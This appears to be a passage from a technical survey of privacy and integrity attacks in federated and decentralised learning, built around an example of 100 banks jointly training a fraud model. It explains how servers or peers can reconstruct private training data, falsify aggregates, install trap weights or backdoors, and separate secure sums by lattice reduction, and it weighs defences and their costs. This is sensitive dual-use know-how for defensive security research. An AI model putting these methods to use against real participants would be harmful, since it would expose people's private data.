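A less conspicuous version of the attack tampers with as few as two parameters. The server trains the target's model so that these parameters receive a gradient only if a chosen record is in the batch, and it makes their gradient zero in everyone else's model. This lets the server test whether a bank's data include a payment it already knows about, but not recover an unknown one. The test was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images.

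### What clients can check

A client whose gradients are all zero can refuse to continue. If the 99 non-target banks do this, too few remain for secure aggregation to finish, and the server gets nothing. The target cannot detect the attack, because its model looks normal. The check misses the two-parameter version, since scattered zero gradients are common in ordinary training.

Comparing models is more reliable, and the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends it. Each bank publishes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the parameters it received, and stops if another bank's hash is different. The hashes usually pass through the server, which could replace them, so the banks must sign them. The comparison therefore requires trustworthy signing keys, and it can add a round of communication.

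Pasquini and colleagues also propose building the check into secure aggregation. In the earlier example, bank A added a random number r to its update and bank B subtracted it. With the check built in, each bank computes r from the banks' shared secret and the model it received. The two numbers cancel if both banks received the same model; otherwise, random noise remains and hides the sum.

Neither check helps when every client receives the same malicious model. Boenisch and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that clients have no foolproof way to recognise such a model, because they don't know each other's data and a phone receives the model only occasionally. The 100 banks are in a better position because they take part in every round. If they can verify the combined update, each can apply it to the old model and calculate the new one without the server. They must still agree on the starting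 parameters and architecture, or the server could plant a leaking layer before training begins.

Signing keys protect against Sybils only if somebody trustworthy controls registration, because a malicious server that runs registration can give keys to its own Sybils. Pasquini and colleagues assume that registration is trustworthy.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Noise can protect a client even when the server isolates that client's update, but a malicious server can leave the noise out if the server is responsible for adding it.

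In *local* differential privacy, each client limits the length of its update to c and adds noise with standard deviation σc to every parameter. In the *distributed* version, each of M clients adds noise with standard deviation

σc / √(M − 1)

and relies on the others to supply the rest. With 100 clients, each adds about a tenth of the full amount. If the other 99 are Sybils that add none, this tenth is the target's only protection.

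A server can also remove some of the noise by averaging copies of the same record, which may appear in as many as 70 neurons' gradients with trap weights. Because the limit c applies to a whole layer, the server can also concentrate the gradient in a few neurons, where it stands out from the noise.

However, most of the reconstructions shown in the 2023 paper use σ = 0.1. At that setting, even the full noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of the limit on an update, which is a weak guarantee even if every participant is honest. The experiments show that Sybils can remove most of the intended protection, but not that an attacker could defeat strong local noise.

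Local noise makes the model less accurate. If 100 clients each add the full amount, the noise in their sum has ten times the standard deviation it would have under the distributed version. Boenisch and colleagues therefore conclude that clients should take part only if they trust the server or accept this loss of accuracy. To avoid this choice, they suggest that participants generate the noise together by secure multi-party computation, so that nobody can leave it out. In 2023 they considered the known methods for doing this too inefficient for updates with many parameters.

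Pasquini and colleagues' attack preserves more of the distributed noise, because honest clients still add their shares of it even when their gradients are zero. But any information the server can extract from the sum must have come from the target.

### Language models and realistic settings

Text long seemed harder to reconstruct than images, because a search can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but cannot move gradually from one word to another. Recent attacks have reduced this protection. Feng, Chegne and Ma (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, recovered up to 92.9% of the private text by combining continuous and discrete search. They improved on an earlier approach by up to 48.5% in practical settings and 28.9% in benchmark settings. *SOMP* (2026) separates texts mixed together in one gradient and improves most on earlier attacks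 when the texts are long and the batches larger.

Many attacks on text assume that clients retrain every parameter of a language model. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is unrepresentative, because clients typically freeze the original model and train only small added parts called adapters. Results for full retraining therefore provide little evidence of how much an adapter update reveals.

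*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) makes a broader version of this criticism by comparing inversion with poisoning, where several attacks that had looked highly effective did much less damage under realistic conditions. Passive attacks on images fit this view, since their success drops quickly as batches grow. *TIGER* (2026), by contrast, warns that the failure of existing attacks on text may understate the risk, because these attacks often rely on computationally heavy searches, strong language models or filters that small numerical errors can disrupt.

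Both warnings seem right. A bank that trains on large batches and sends a single averaged update is probably safe from most passive attacks, but new attacks may succeed where known ones fail. The banks also send updates every round, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate information over many rounds. An update that reveals little by itself may therefore reveal more when combined with later ones.

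### Is unequal power the cause?

Franzese and colleagues call asymmetric power "the fundamental requirement" for malicious servers to breach privacy, and give this as the reason for sharing the server's role among peers. The attacks differ in the powers they need:

| Attack | Read single updates | Set parameters | Choose participants | Register identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive inversion | yes, unless the sum covers few records | no | no | no |
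| Trap weights | yes, unless the sum covers few records | yes | no | no |
| Threshold layer | no | yes, the same for all | no | no |
| Different models for different clients | no | yes, separately for each client | no | no |
| Round filled with Sybils | no | not essential, but helps | yes | yes |

The claim is well supported for a central server. Each attack uses the server's ability to read individual clients' updates, choose who takes part or decide which parameters clients train, and ordinary clients can do none of these things to each other.

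Giving peers equal power does not necessarily protect their data. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) shows that when all peers send readable updates to their neighbours, each can try to reconstruct the others' records. Hiding individual updates may not be enough either, because *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that colluding neighbours can recover them from the different sums they see.

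*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack in which an honest-but-curious client with no special powers reconstructs other clients' text from the aggregated updates. The client works in several passes, each using the part of the aggregate that the text recovered so far does not explain. The attack shows that training data can still be reconstructed without the server's advantages, though it is not strictly a counterexample to the claim, which concerns malicious servers.

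The powers in the table are dangerous whether one party holds them or everyone does, so a protocol has to withhold them from every peer. Franzese and colleagues' protocol does much of this by giving committee members only secret shares of the updates and having peers accept the new model that the majority of the committee returns. A corrupted minority therefore can't read an update or set the parameters. But the protocol's confidentiality guarantee does not cover what the combined result reveals, which the curious client exploits. The banks would need differential privacy to put a formal limit on that leak.

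## Aggregators that change the global model

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but does not stop it from falsifying their sum. The server still computes the total and sends out the result, so it can add any value to the total before sending it. It can therefore deliver a false model without knowing any individual update.

### Ways to falsify the result

Suppose 60 banks send 1 for some parameter and 40 send −1, so the correct average is 0.2. A server that wants the parameter to fall has several options:

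| What the server does | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out 30 of the banks that sent 1 | (30 − 40) / 70 | −0.14 |
| Adds 50 invented updates of −1 | (60 − 90) / 150 | −0.20 |
| Triples the weight of the banks that sent −1 | (60 − 120) / 180 | −0.33 |
| Ignores the updates and makes up a result | none | anything |

Omitting updates is the easiest to excuse, because clients sometimes drop out for innocent reasons. Reweighting can look legitimate in systems that give more weight to clients with more data, since a bank usually can't check how many records its competitors have. Making up the result gives the server the most power, because it can train a backdoor into the model without having to get it past a filter.

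A server can also send different models to different clients. The previous section described this as a way to isolate one bank's update, but a corrupted server could use it to give the correct fraud model to the attacker's ten banks and a slightly worse one to their 90 competitors. Comparing signed hashes would expose this only if the ten banks reported the model they use, and they could publicly accept the worse model while getting the correct one privately.

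Robust aggregation does not protect against an aggregator that changes the global model. The median limits how far ten corrupted banks can move the result, but only if the aggregator computes it. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, point out that the usual defences against poisoning all assume honest execution. A corrupted server can also misuse a robust rule by altering similarity scores or thresholds so that honest updates count as suspicious. Robust rules may also make omitted updates harder to notice, because they routinely reject updates. Krum returns one update out of 100, so the other 99 banks don't expect to find theirs in the result.

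### What one client can detect

A bank knows its own update u and the published average T. If the average is correct, the other 99 updates must add up to 100T − u. Some set of updates always has that sum, so the bank can't rule out any result. A cap on the size of updates helps very little. If every update lies between −1 and 1, a bank that sent 1 knows only that the average is at least (1 − 99)/100 = −0.98, so it can't reject −0.14, −0.20 or −0.33. The 60 banks that sent 1 could expose the fraud together if they showed each other their updates, because 60 updates of 1 mean the average is at least (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2.

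As with poisoned updates, a bank that tests the new model on its own records will notice only large losses of accuracy. A client can also check whether the new model is a plausible next step from the old one. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues designed two such tests in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019). In both, the client predicts the new model by applying its own gradient to the old one. The first test measures how much the client's gradient changes between the old model and the received one, relative to the size of the predicted step, and rejects the received model if this ratio is unusually high compared with earlier rounds. An attacker can carefully build a false model that passes this test but is far from the correct one, so the second test limits the distance between the received model and the prediction.

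That limit is very loose. With 100 banks, ten of them corrupted, and the synchronisation interval used in the experiments, a bank would accept a model whose distance from the bank's prediction is more than 2,000 times the length of the bank's own step. The underlying theory also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same source, which is doubtful for banks with different customers.

### Checking the result against commitments

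If every bank published its update, anyone could recompute the result, but the updates would no longer be confidential. Verifiable aggregation instead uses commitments, which fix a value without revealing it, as in the random draw described earlier. In some commitment schemes, multiplying the commitments to two values gives a commitment to their sum.

For example, let the commitment to a number u be 2ᵘ modulo 101. Bank A commits to 3 by publishing 8, and bank B commits to 4 by publishing 16. The product of the commitments is 128, which is 27 modulo 101. If the server announces the correct sum, 7, anyone can compute 2⁷ = 128 and get the same 27. If it announces 8, the result is 256, which is 54 modulo 101, and the check fails.

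This simple version hides a value poorly when there are few possibilities, because anyone can try them all. Lesaignoux and colleagues use *Pedersen commitments*, which also mix in a secret random number, so the commitment alone reveals nothing about the update. For a plain sum, a round could run as follows:

1. Each bank converts its update to whole numbers and commits to each of them. It signs the commitments together with the round number, so that nobody can reuse them later, and posts them on a public board from which nothing can disappear.
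2. At the deadline, the list closes. Every commitment with a valid signature counts as an input.
3. The banks send the server their updates and random numbers.
4. The server publishes the sum of the updates and the sum of the random numbers.
5. Anyone can multiply the commitments on the list and check that the product matches the published sums.

Closing the list before the banks send their updates stops the attacker from tailoring its own updates to everyone else's, as in *PoCQ*.

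*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) traces the idea to VerifyNet and VeriFL, two schemes from 2020 that use hashes with a similar additive property. A later scheme, LightVeriFL, checks several rounds in one batch. This saves work, but clients may not discover a false result until several rounds later.

Multiplying commitments verifies only sums. For a robust rule, the server also has to show that it rejected the right updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Their rule scores each update by how closely its direction matches the average direction (cosine similarity) and discards updates that score below a public threshold. The server proves that it computed the scores correctly from the committed updates, that it marked each update with a hidden 1 or 0 according to the threshold,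 and that the result is the average of the updates marked 1. Lesaignoux and colleagues avoided the median and Krum because sorting and comparing many distances take a lot of computation to prove.

This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests, which covered six attacks on three datasets with 20 or 30 clients. The average loss was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the median, 4.1 for Krum and 1.8 for the more complex rule they had adapted. However, the score does not depend on an update's length, and the server restores each accepted update's original length before averaging. Unless the protocol also capped the length tightly, a corrupted bank could therefore send a very long update in an acceptable direction, which none of the six attacks does.

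### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the server applied the agreed rule to the listed inputs, but not that the list includes every bank. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, describe a check with this gap. The server declares which clients contributed, so the check passes if the server leaves a client out of both the declaration and the sum.

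Lesaignoux and colleagues close this gap by having verifiers build the list from the public board. The server then can't omit, replace or add an input after the deadline. It could still exclude a bank if it controlled the board and blocked the bank's commitment, or add fictitious banks if it controlled the signing keys. The rule may reject an honest bank even when it is applied correctly. That bank won't find out, because the proof hides all rejections to keep attackers from learning how close to the threshold they can go.

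Poisoned updates remain a problem too, because the server can produce a valid proof for a sum that includes them. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the round will finish. A failed check shows the banks that the result is false but doesn't give them the correct one, and a server can refuse to produce a proof.

The server in this design reads every update, so the reconstruction attacks described in the previous section still work. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately do not address this problem. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) combines secure aggregation with a check on the result, so that clients can verify it without exposing their updates. The method handles linear calculations such as sums, but doing the same for a rule that compares and rejects updates is much harder.

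### What the checks cost

Rajabi and Toorani measured the cost of a light check on models trained with recordings of brain activity. Each client sends an extra party, the notary, five short tags. A tag is a weighted sum of the numbers in the update, and all clients use the same weights, so the clients' tags must add up to the tag of the correct total. These are the costs over 100 rounds for a model with 60,034 parameters:

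| Clients | Aggregation time without the check | With the check | Traffic without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 s | 32 s | 0.25 GB | 0.49 GB |
| 40 | 25 s | 98 s | 1.0 GB | 2.0 GB |
| 70 (one run) | 49 s | 174 s | 1.8 GB | 3.5 GB |

Aggregation took three to four times as long, but it was such a small part of the total running time that the total rose by less than 2%. The extra traffic is about 244 kB per client per round. This is almost exactly the size of one copy of the aggregate, which each client needs for the check, so the tags themselves probably add very little traffic.

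The guarantee is weak. It requires that the notary not collude with the server, and everyone knows the weights before the server publishes its result. Five tags can't uniquely determine 60,034 numbers, so a server that knows the weights can find many false totals with the same tags as the correct one. With weights 3 and 5, for example, the correct total (8, 5) and the false total (3, 8) both have the tag 49. Rajabi and Toorani acknowledge that their check doesn't fully protect against a malicious server, and no server in their experiments cheated.

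*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) uses similar tags but gives the weights to the users. That would not help the 100 banks, since any of the ten corrupted banks could pass the weights to a corrupted server. Choosing the weights at random after the server has committed to its result would be safer.

The proofs of Lesaignoux and colleagues give a much stronger guarantee, but they take minutes to generate and verify and need hundreds of megabytes of storage. These requirements grow with the number of clients times the number of parameters. They may be acceptable for banks that train a small model a few times a year, but would be a heavy burden for a large neural network.

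### Swarm Learning

Participants can take turns being the server instead of checking a single one. *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, 2021) presents such a system for hospitals. The system uses a permissioned blockchain, a shared ledger open only to approved members, to admit participants and elect a leader. The leader merges everyone's parameters at each synchronisation. In simulations with more than 16,400 blood samples and 95,000 chest X-rays, the merged models outperformed those trained at individual sites.

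These experiments tested accuracy, not resistance to attack. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues write that the blockchain provides "robust measures against dishonest participants". It plausibly keeps out outsiders and Sybils, since only approved members can join. But controlling who joins doesn't verify that the leader merged the parameters correctly. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* more accurately describes the arrangement as a central server that changes during training. Each leader can falsify the result during its turn in any of the ways described above.

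Franzese and colleagues object that Swarm Learning supports neither confidential updates nor robust aggregation. The second objection is slightly too strong, because the software offers the median as a merging rule. However, the leader computes the median, so this protects the banks only when the leader is honest.

If the 100 banks chose a leader at random for each merge, the attacker would lead about one merge in ten. Over 20 merges, the chance that it led at least once would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A single bank chosen at random to lead throughout would have only a 10% chance of being corrupted, but a corrupted one would control every round. Rotation therefore seems worse for privacy, since one turn is enough to read an update from every bank. It is probably better for accuracy, because later honest training can repair some of the damage. No training follows the last merge, however, so a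 corrupted leader could then deliver any model it liked. *SwarmMAP*, which uses Swarm Learning software to classify cells, ends with a merge that gives all participants the finished model.

### Replicated servers

El-Mhamdi and colleagues run several servers in parallel, each with its own copy of the model. Every client, or worker, collects models from several servers, takes the median of each parameter, computes a gradient at the resulting model and sends it to all the servers. Each server combines the gradients with a robust rule and updates its copy. The copies drift apart slightly because messages arrive at different times, so the servers periodically exchange models and take the median of those too. Keeping the copies identical would require far more communication, but because they differ, clients can't simply accept the model that most servers send.

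The system needs at least 3f + 2 servers to tolerate f corrupted ones. Five servers can tolerate one corrupted server, 32 can tolerate ten, and if all 100 banks acted as servers, they could tolerate 32. With five servers, a client waits for only four answers, since a corrupted server may never reply. If three honest servers send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the corrupted one sends 50, the client takes the median, 1.15. Even if the corrupted server sends a different model to every client, each client's median lies within the range of the honest answers.

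In experiments with up to 20 workers and six servers, training still reached high accuracy when one server reversed the model's sign, replaced the parameters with random numbers, set a tenth of them to zero or multiplied each by 1.035. Without any attack, the system took about 32% longer than ordinary training to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its final accuracy was around 5% lower.

The 100 banks would also need a different robust rule, because this one selects the group of gradients that lie closest together, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 banks out of 100.

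Replication weakens privacy because every server receives every gradient in readable form, so a single corrupted server can attempt to reconstruct data from all the clients. If the banks drew five servers at random from among themselves, at least one would be corrupted about 42% of the time, compared with 10% for a single server. About 8% of the time, two or more would be corrupted, which exceeds the limit for a correct result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had a different setting in mind, such as one bank training a model among its own branches, where it matters less that several machines can read the gradients. They leave open how to design an efficient system for participants that have different data and no separate servers.

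## Networks in which every peer averages its neighbours' models

Rotating or replicating the server still leaves some machine that collects everyone's updates, but gossip averaging does not. Each bank trains its own copy of the fraud model and exchanges it with a few other banks, its neighbours in the network. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso argue that this design is less private than federated learning. They also found that its supporters, who often call it more private, gave no evidence for this.

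### One round of gossip averaging

Their analysis uses a typical protocol called D-PSGD. All peers start from the same parameters. In each round, peer v takes a training step on a batch of its own records,

w′ᵥ = wᵥ − η·gᵥ

where gᵥ is the gradient and η is the step size. It sends w′ᵥ to its neighbours, receives their models, and takes the average:

new wᵥ = (sum of w′ᵤ for every u in N(v)) / |N(v)|

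Here N(v) contains v and its neighbours, and |N(v)| is the number of peers in it. If bank A has 2 for some parameter after training and its neighbours B and C have 4 and 9, A's new value is the average of the three, 5. B has different neighbours, so it will probably get a different value. The copies become more alike as training continues, until all peers hold the same model, a state called consensus.

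Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, show that ordinary federated learning is a special case of decentralized learning in which the network is a star with the server at its centre. In gossip averaging, every peer is the centre of a small star made up of itself and its neighbours. Each peer reads its neighbours' updates, as a server would, and its neighbours average whatever it sends directly into their own models.

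In these networks, a bank's exposure depends on its neighbours. If each of the 100 banks had four randomly chosen neighbours, about 35% of the honest banks would have at least one of the ten corrupted banks as a neighbour. With 20 neighbours each, the figure would be 91%. A single randomly chosen server had only a 10% chance of being corrupted, but a corrupted server would have exposed every bank.

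### Sparse and dense networks

Giving each bank few neighbours makes each update more revealing, even though it seems safer. Suppose the banks form a long chain. The first bank's new model gives a weight of 1/2 to the second bank's update. The fifth bank's update passes through three other banks' averages and first arrives with a weight of only 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/54. Each bank's model therefore reflects mostly its own records and those of banks nearby. Pasquini and colleagues call this *local generalisation*. In federated learning, by contrast, every client's update enters the global model with equal weight.

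More links between peers spread information faster and make the models more alike, but they also let each peer see and compare more individual updates. Pasquini and colleagues call this *system knowledge*. They conclude that no network avoids both dissimilar models and system knowledge, because removing one problem makes the other worse.

### Testing whether a record was used

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether a victim trained on it. In the simple version that Pasquini and colleagues use, the attacker runs the victim's model on the record and guesses that the victim trained on it if the model is unusually confident in the right answer.

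They trained image classifiers on three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10), mainly in two networks. One was a torus of 36 peers, a grid whose edges wrap around so that each peer has four neighbours. The other copied a real social network of 32 people with an average of 5.74 links each. They compared these with federated learning, where the attacker saw only the global model. To account for the different speeds at which gossip and federated training progress, they compared models that were equally overfitted, meaning those with the same gap between accuracy on training data and on new data.

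The attack generally worked better on a neighbour's model than on the global model. Neighbours' models still leaked where the models barely overfitted and the global model leaked almost nothing. The difference disappeared once the peers' models reached consensus. It shrank when peers had more neighbours, and grew when the network expanded to 64 or 128 peers with still only four neighbours each. Taking two or three training steps between exchanges also increased the leak. Each peer in these experiments held a random share of the records. Banks with different kinds of customers would probably have models that differ more, which should make the attack easier.

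An attacker with several neighbours can also subtract the others' models to isolate what the victim's own data contributed. If the attacker receives or holds k models in total, including its own, it computes

k·w′ᵥ − (sum of the other k − 1 models)

Suppose k is 5, the victim sent 1.2 for some parameter, and the other four values are all 1.0. The result is 5 × 1.2 − 4 × 1.0 = 2.0, so the victim's deviation from the others has grown from 0.2 to 1.0. This works best when the models are close to each other. Early in training, the other models poorly approximate what the victim's model would have been without its own data, and testing the received model directly works better. The attacker can measure how far apart the models are and choose the test accordingly. Either test needs only one round, so changing neighbours every round would not prevent the attack.

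### Recovering a neighbour's gradient

Gradient inversion requires the victim's gradient, but a neighbour receives only the victim's updated model, w′ᵥ. To get the gradient, the neighbour must also know wᵥ, the model from which the victim started the round. It knows wᵥ in the first round, when all peers have the same model, and again at consensus. In other rounds, it can calculate wᵥ if it is linked to all of the victim's other neighbours, because wᵥ is the average of the models that the victim and all its neighbours sent in the previous round.

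For example, suppose the victim's only neighbours are the attacker and one honest bank. In the last round the victim sent 3, the attacker 4 and the honest bank 8, so the victim must have started this round at their average, 5. If it now sends 4.9 and the step size is 0.1, its gradient is (5 − 4.9)/0.1 = 1. An attacker that doesn't know who the victim's neighbours are can try different groups of the models it received and pick the group whose average is closest to the victim's new model, because a single training step changes the model only slightly.

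Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct recognisable photographs from batches of 16. Once the attacker has the gradient, they can invert it as well as a federated server could. The attacker needs to stay connected to the victim for only two rounds.

### Echoes and overrides

Attackers that send false models can do more. If update sizes are limited, a client in federated learning with 100 banks controls at most a hundredth of the average. A peer in the torus controls a fifth of each neighbour's new model, and it can send each neighbour a different model.

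In the *echo attack*, the attacker isolates the victim's contribution as above and sends it back in place of its own model. It also sends this to its other neighbours, who pass some of it on to the victim. The victim's model then overfits to the victim's own data, which makes membership inference easier. The attacker needs no training data. Pasquini and colleagues report that the attack raised the generalisation error, their measure of overfitting, about fourfold. In their appendix, the victim's error on the torus with CIFAR-100 was on average about ten times that of peers who were not targets. Victims with few neighbours suffered most, and the leak remained high even at consensus.

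The *state-override attack* replaces the victim's model altogether. If the attacker wants the victim to end up with parameters T, it sends

|N(v)|·T − (sum of the models from everyone else in N(v))

This is the same calculation that lets one client choose the result of a plain average, but here the attacker can choose a different result for each victim. In one round it can install parameters designed to leak data, and in the next it can read the resulting gradient. Pasquini and colleagues did this with the trap weights described earlier and reconstructed photographs from a batch of 64. An attacker could instead install a backdoor or random parameters.

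For the attack to work, the attacker must be linked to all of the victim's neighbours and must be rushing (sending its own model last). Rushing mattered little in a small test network, where an attacker that used the previous round's models instead of the current round's still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's parameters.

The first condition is a more serious obstacle. In the torus, no two neighbours of a peer are linked to each other, so a lone attacker with only its four assigned links cannot see all of a neighbour's neighbours. It needs three more links or some accomplices. Pasquini and colleagues assume that peers can choose their neighbours, as many gossip protocols allow. The 100 banks could fix their links in advance, but whoever designs the network could link itself to everyone. Drawing the links at random, using commitments as in the earlier example, would prevent this,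 but it would not stop membership inference or the echo attack, which need only one link to the victim.

The override also relies on a plain average. If T is far from the victim's current model, the forged message must be much further away, so a victim that clips distant updates would not adopt T in one round. Pasquini and colleagues say that robust rules can hamper the attack but not prevent it, though they tested clipping only against the echo attack. In that test, clipping around the peer's own model made the leak worse, because the peer learned less from others and its model reflected its own data more strongly.

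Their broadest claim is that no network protects honest users from a curious peer as well as federated learning protects them from a curious client. The evidence supports this for gossip averaging with readable updates, but the comparison leaves out the federated server. A corrupted server that can read updates can attack all 90 honest banks, while a corrupted bank in a sparse network can attack only a few. Gossip averaging replaces one very powerful party with many that have local power, so it is clearly worse only if the server would have been honest or unable to read the updates.

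### Secure aggregation between neighbours

The obvious remedy is for each bank to run secure aggregation with its neighbours, so that it learns only the average of their models. In most cases, this would stop a lone attacker from isolating contributions, recovering gradients or overriding models. If every bank were linked to every other, curious peers would learn no more than curious clients do in federated learning. But each bank would then have to communicate as much as a server does, and would also bear the overhead of the cryptography. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had already warned in 2019 that secure aggregation doesn't fit easily into fully decentralised algorithms.

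Even with secure aggregation, two colluding peers can sometimes recover a neighbour's model by subtracting one sum from the other. Suppose corrupted bank A has three honest neighbours that send 2, 4 and 7, and corrupted bank B has only the first two. After removing their own values, A learns the sum 13 and B learns 6, so the third bank must have sent 7. Better cryptography doesn't help, because both sums are correct and both banks are entitled to them. Connecting every peer to every other doesn't necessarily help either, because practical protocols allow for peers that drop out, and B can pretend that the victim dropped out. Requiring a minimum number of participants prevents this only if leaving out one peer would take the group below the minimum.

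### Separating the sums by lattice reduction

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) show that colluders can also recover individual updates when their neighbourhoods differ in more complicated ways. The colluders are semi-honest and pool the averages they receive, but they don't know the honest peers' models or their weights in each average.

Suppose two honest banks send x and y, and three colluders receive

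h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x + 2y, h₃ = 2x + y

without knowing the coefficients. If x = 5 and y = 3 for one parameter, they see 8, 11 and 13. If x = 1 and y = 4 for another, they see 5, 9 and 6. In both cases 3h₁ − h₂ − h₃ = 0, and the same is true of every other parameter, because the coefficients never change within a round. The colluders can find this relation from the data. The hidden coefficients of x across the three sums, (1, 1, 2), must satisfy it too, and so must those of y, (1, 2, 1). If the colluders know that all coefficients are whole numbers from 0 to 2, no other possibilities remain except all zeros. They can then solve for the two models, though they may not know which bank sent which.

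When every coefficient is 0 or 1, cryptographers call this the *hidden subset sum problem*. Real weights are fractions, so the attackers multiply by a common denominator to get whole numbers. They then find the relations and list candidate coefficients using lattice reduction, a family of algorithms for finding short vectors among whole-number combinations of given vectors. They discard candidates that contradict what they know about the network.

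The time the attackers need can grow exponentially with the number of honest peers involved. However, sparse networks break up into small parts that the attackers can solve separately. Colluders with no honest neighbours add no information, and a colluder with exactly one honest neighbour can find that neighbour's model by subtraction. In simulated networks of 100 and 200 peers, most of the parts left after removing these easy cases had at most ten peers.

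Yu, Ji and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting. These are the shares in which the list of candidates included all the true coefficients:

| Network | Weights | 60% corrupted | 70% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 peers, 20 links | unequal | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| 20 peers, 40 links | unequal | not reported | 72% | 97% |
| 10 peers, 20 links | equal | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| 20 peers, 40 links | equal | 79% | 98% | 100% |
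| 30 peers, 60 links | equal | 79% | 93% | 100% |
| 40 peers, 80 links | equal | 44% | 75% | 97% |

Even if the true coefficients are on the list, the colluders may not be able to identify them. In ten detailed examples with ten peers, unequal weights and 60% corruption, the attack found the true coefficients nine times. When the colluders knew who their neighbours were, one of these nine cases left a single possible solution and the others left between 3 and 100. When they knew nothing about their neighbours, there were between about 22,000 and 11.6 million possible solutions. At 70% corruption, seven of nine successful cases had a unique solution if the colluders knew who their neighbours were. Some wrong solutions still produced recognisable images, so colluders may learn something without finding the right one.

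Once the attackers have the right update, secure aggregation no longer protects the data. In one test with short social media posts, the attack recovered the numerical representation of all four victims' posts exactly. Converting these back into words was less reliable, but it reproduced one post, "Where are all the banana slugs?", perfectly. Most of these tests used batches of one record. With batches of up to eight photographs, inversion worked about as well on the recovered updates as on the originals, so any remaining protection came from batching.

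#### Limits of the attack

The success rates are weak evidence about a group with 10% corruption, because Yu, Ji and colleagues selected networks that looked solvable. A unique solution requires at least as many colluders as honest peers in the part under attack. Ten colluding banks scattered among 100 would rarely meet this condition, although they could create a vulnerable part of the network if they could choose their neighbours. In random networks with two-way links, most honest peers became vulnerable only when 40% to 60% of all peers were corrupted. Sparse networks with one-way links were vulnerable at lower levels of corruption.

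The lattice attack also requires the colluders' sums to differ. If all 100 banks are linked to each other and use equal weights, every colluder gets the same sum, so the attack fails however many collude. It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when everyone knows the starting model. In later rounds it recovers the victim's model after training, which is still useful for membership inference, but not the change made in that round. A peer with no corrupted neighbours is safe within a single round, but not necessarily over many. Yu, Ji and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Mrini and colleagues that combines observations from many rounds of gossip without secure aggregation. It assumes that each peer's gradient stays roughly constant.

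Noise hinders the attack only if it disturbs the relation between the sums. When Yu, Ji and colleagues added noise to each average for differential privacy, even a version of the attack designed to tolerate errors found only 25% to 50% of the true coefficient vectors, too few to complete the attack. When each peer instead added noise to its own model before aggregation, the attack still separated the models, leaving the noise in each model as the data's only protection.

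This is difficult in gossip networks because they have no trusted party to add noise to the averages. Peers could each add a share of the noise, as in distributed differential privacy, but if a peer uses the same noisy model in every neighbourhood, the relation still holds, and the attack would expose that peer's model with only its own share of noise. Small neighbourhoods also need larger shares. By the formula given earlier, each member of a group of five must add about five times as much noise as each member of a group of 100, which reduces accuracy.

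### The case that decentralisation helps

Li and colleagues argue that the training protocol matters more than the shape of the network. Gossip averaging separates training from aggregation. In *joint optimisation*, peers instead solve one problem together, minimising their total error subject to the condition that neighbours end up with the same model.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, analyse two such methods, ADMM and PDMM. (Wenrui Yu and Qiongxiu Li are also authors of the lattice attack, which targets gossip averaging.) In PDMM, each peer i has an extra variable z for each neighbour j, which pushes their models towards agreement. In each round it chooses the w that minimises

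fᵢ(w) + (sum over neighbours j of ±zᵢⱼ·w) + (ρdᵢ/2)·‖w‖²

where fᵢ is the error on its own data, dᵢ is its number of neighbours and ρ is a constant. One end of each link uses a plus sign and the other a minus sign. The peer then calculates its neighbour's next variable, zⱼᵢ = zᵢⱼ ± 2ρw.

To keep their gradients private, the peers begin with random values of z, which they exchange over encrypted links, and afterwards send only the changes. An attacker that sees the changes but not the starting values can calculate a peer's gradient plus an unknown constant. If the gradient falls from 5 to 4.2 and the constant is 37, the attacker calculates 42 and then 41.2, so it learns that the gradient fell by 0.8 but not that it started at 5. The constants cancel across each connected group of honest peers, so the attacker also learns the sum of that group's gradients.

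Yu, Li and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, the amount by which the attacker's observations reduce the attacker's uncertainty about the data. They prove that joint optimisation never leaks more than their centralised alternative. In experiments where 50 peers with two records each trained neural networks, reconstructions from changes in the gradient were worse than reconstructions from the gradients themselves. The reconstructions from changes became much worse late in training, when the gradient barely changes. Membership inference was also less successful.

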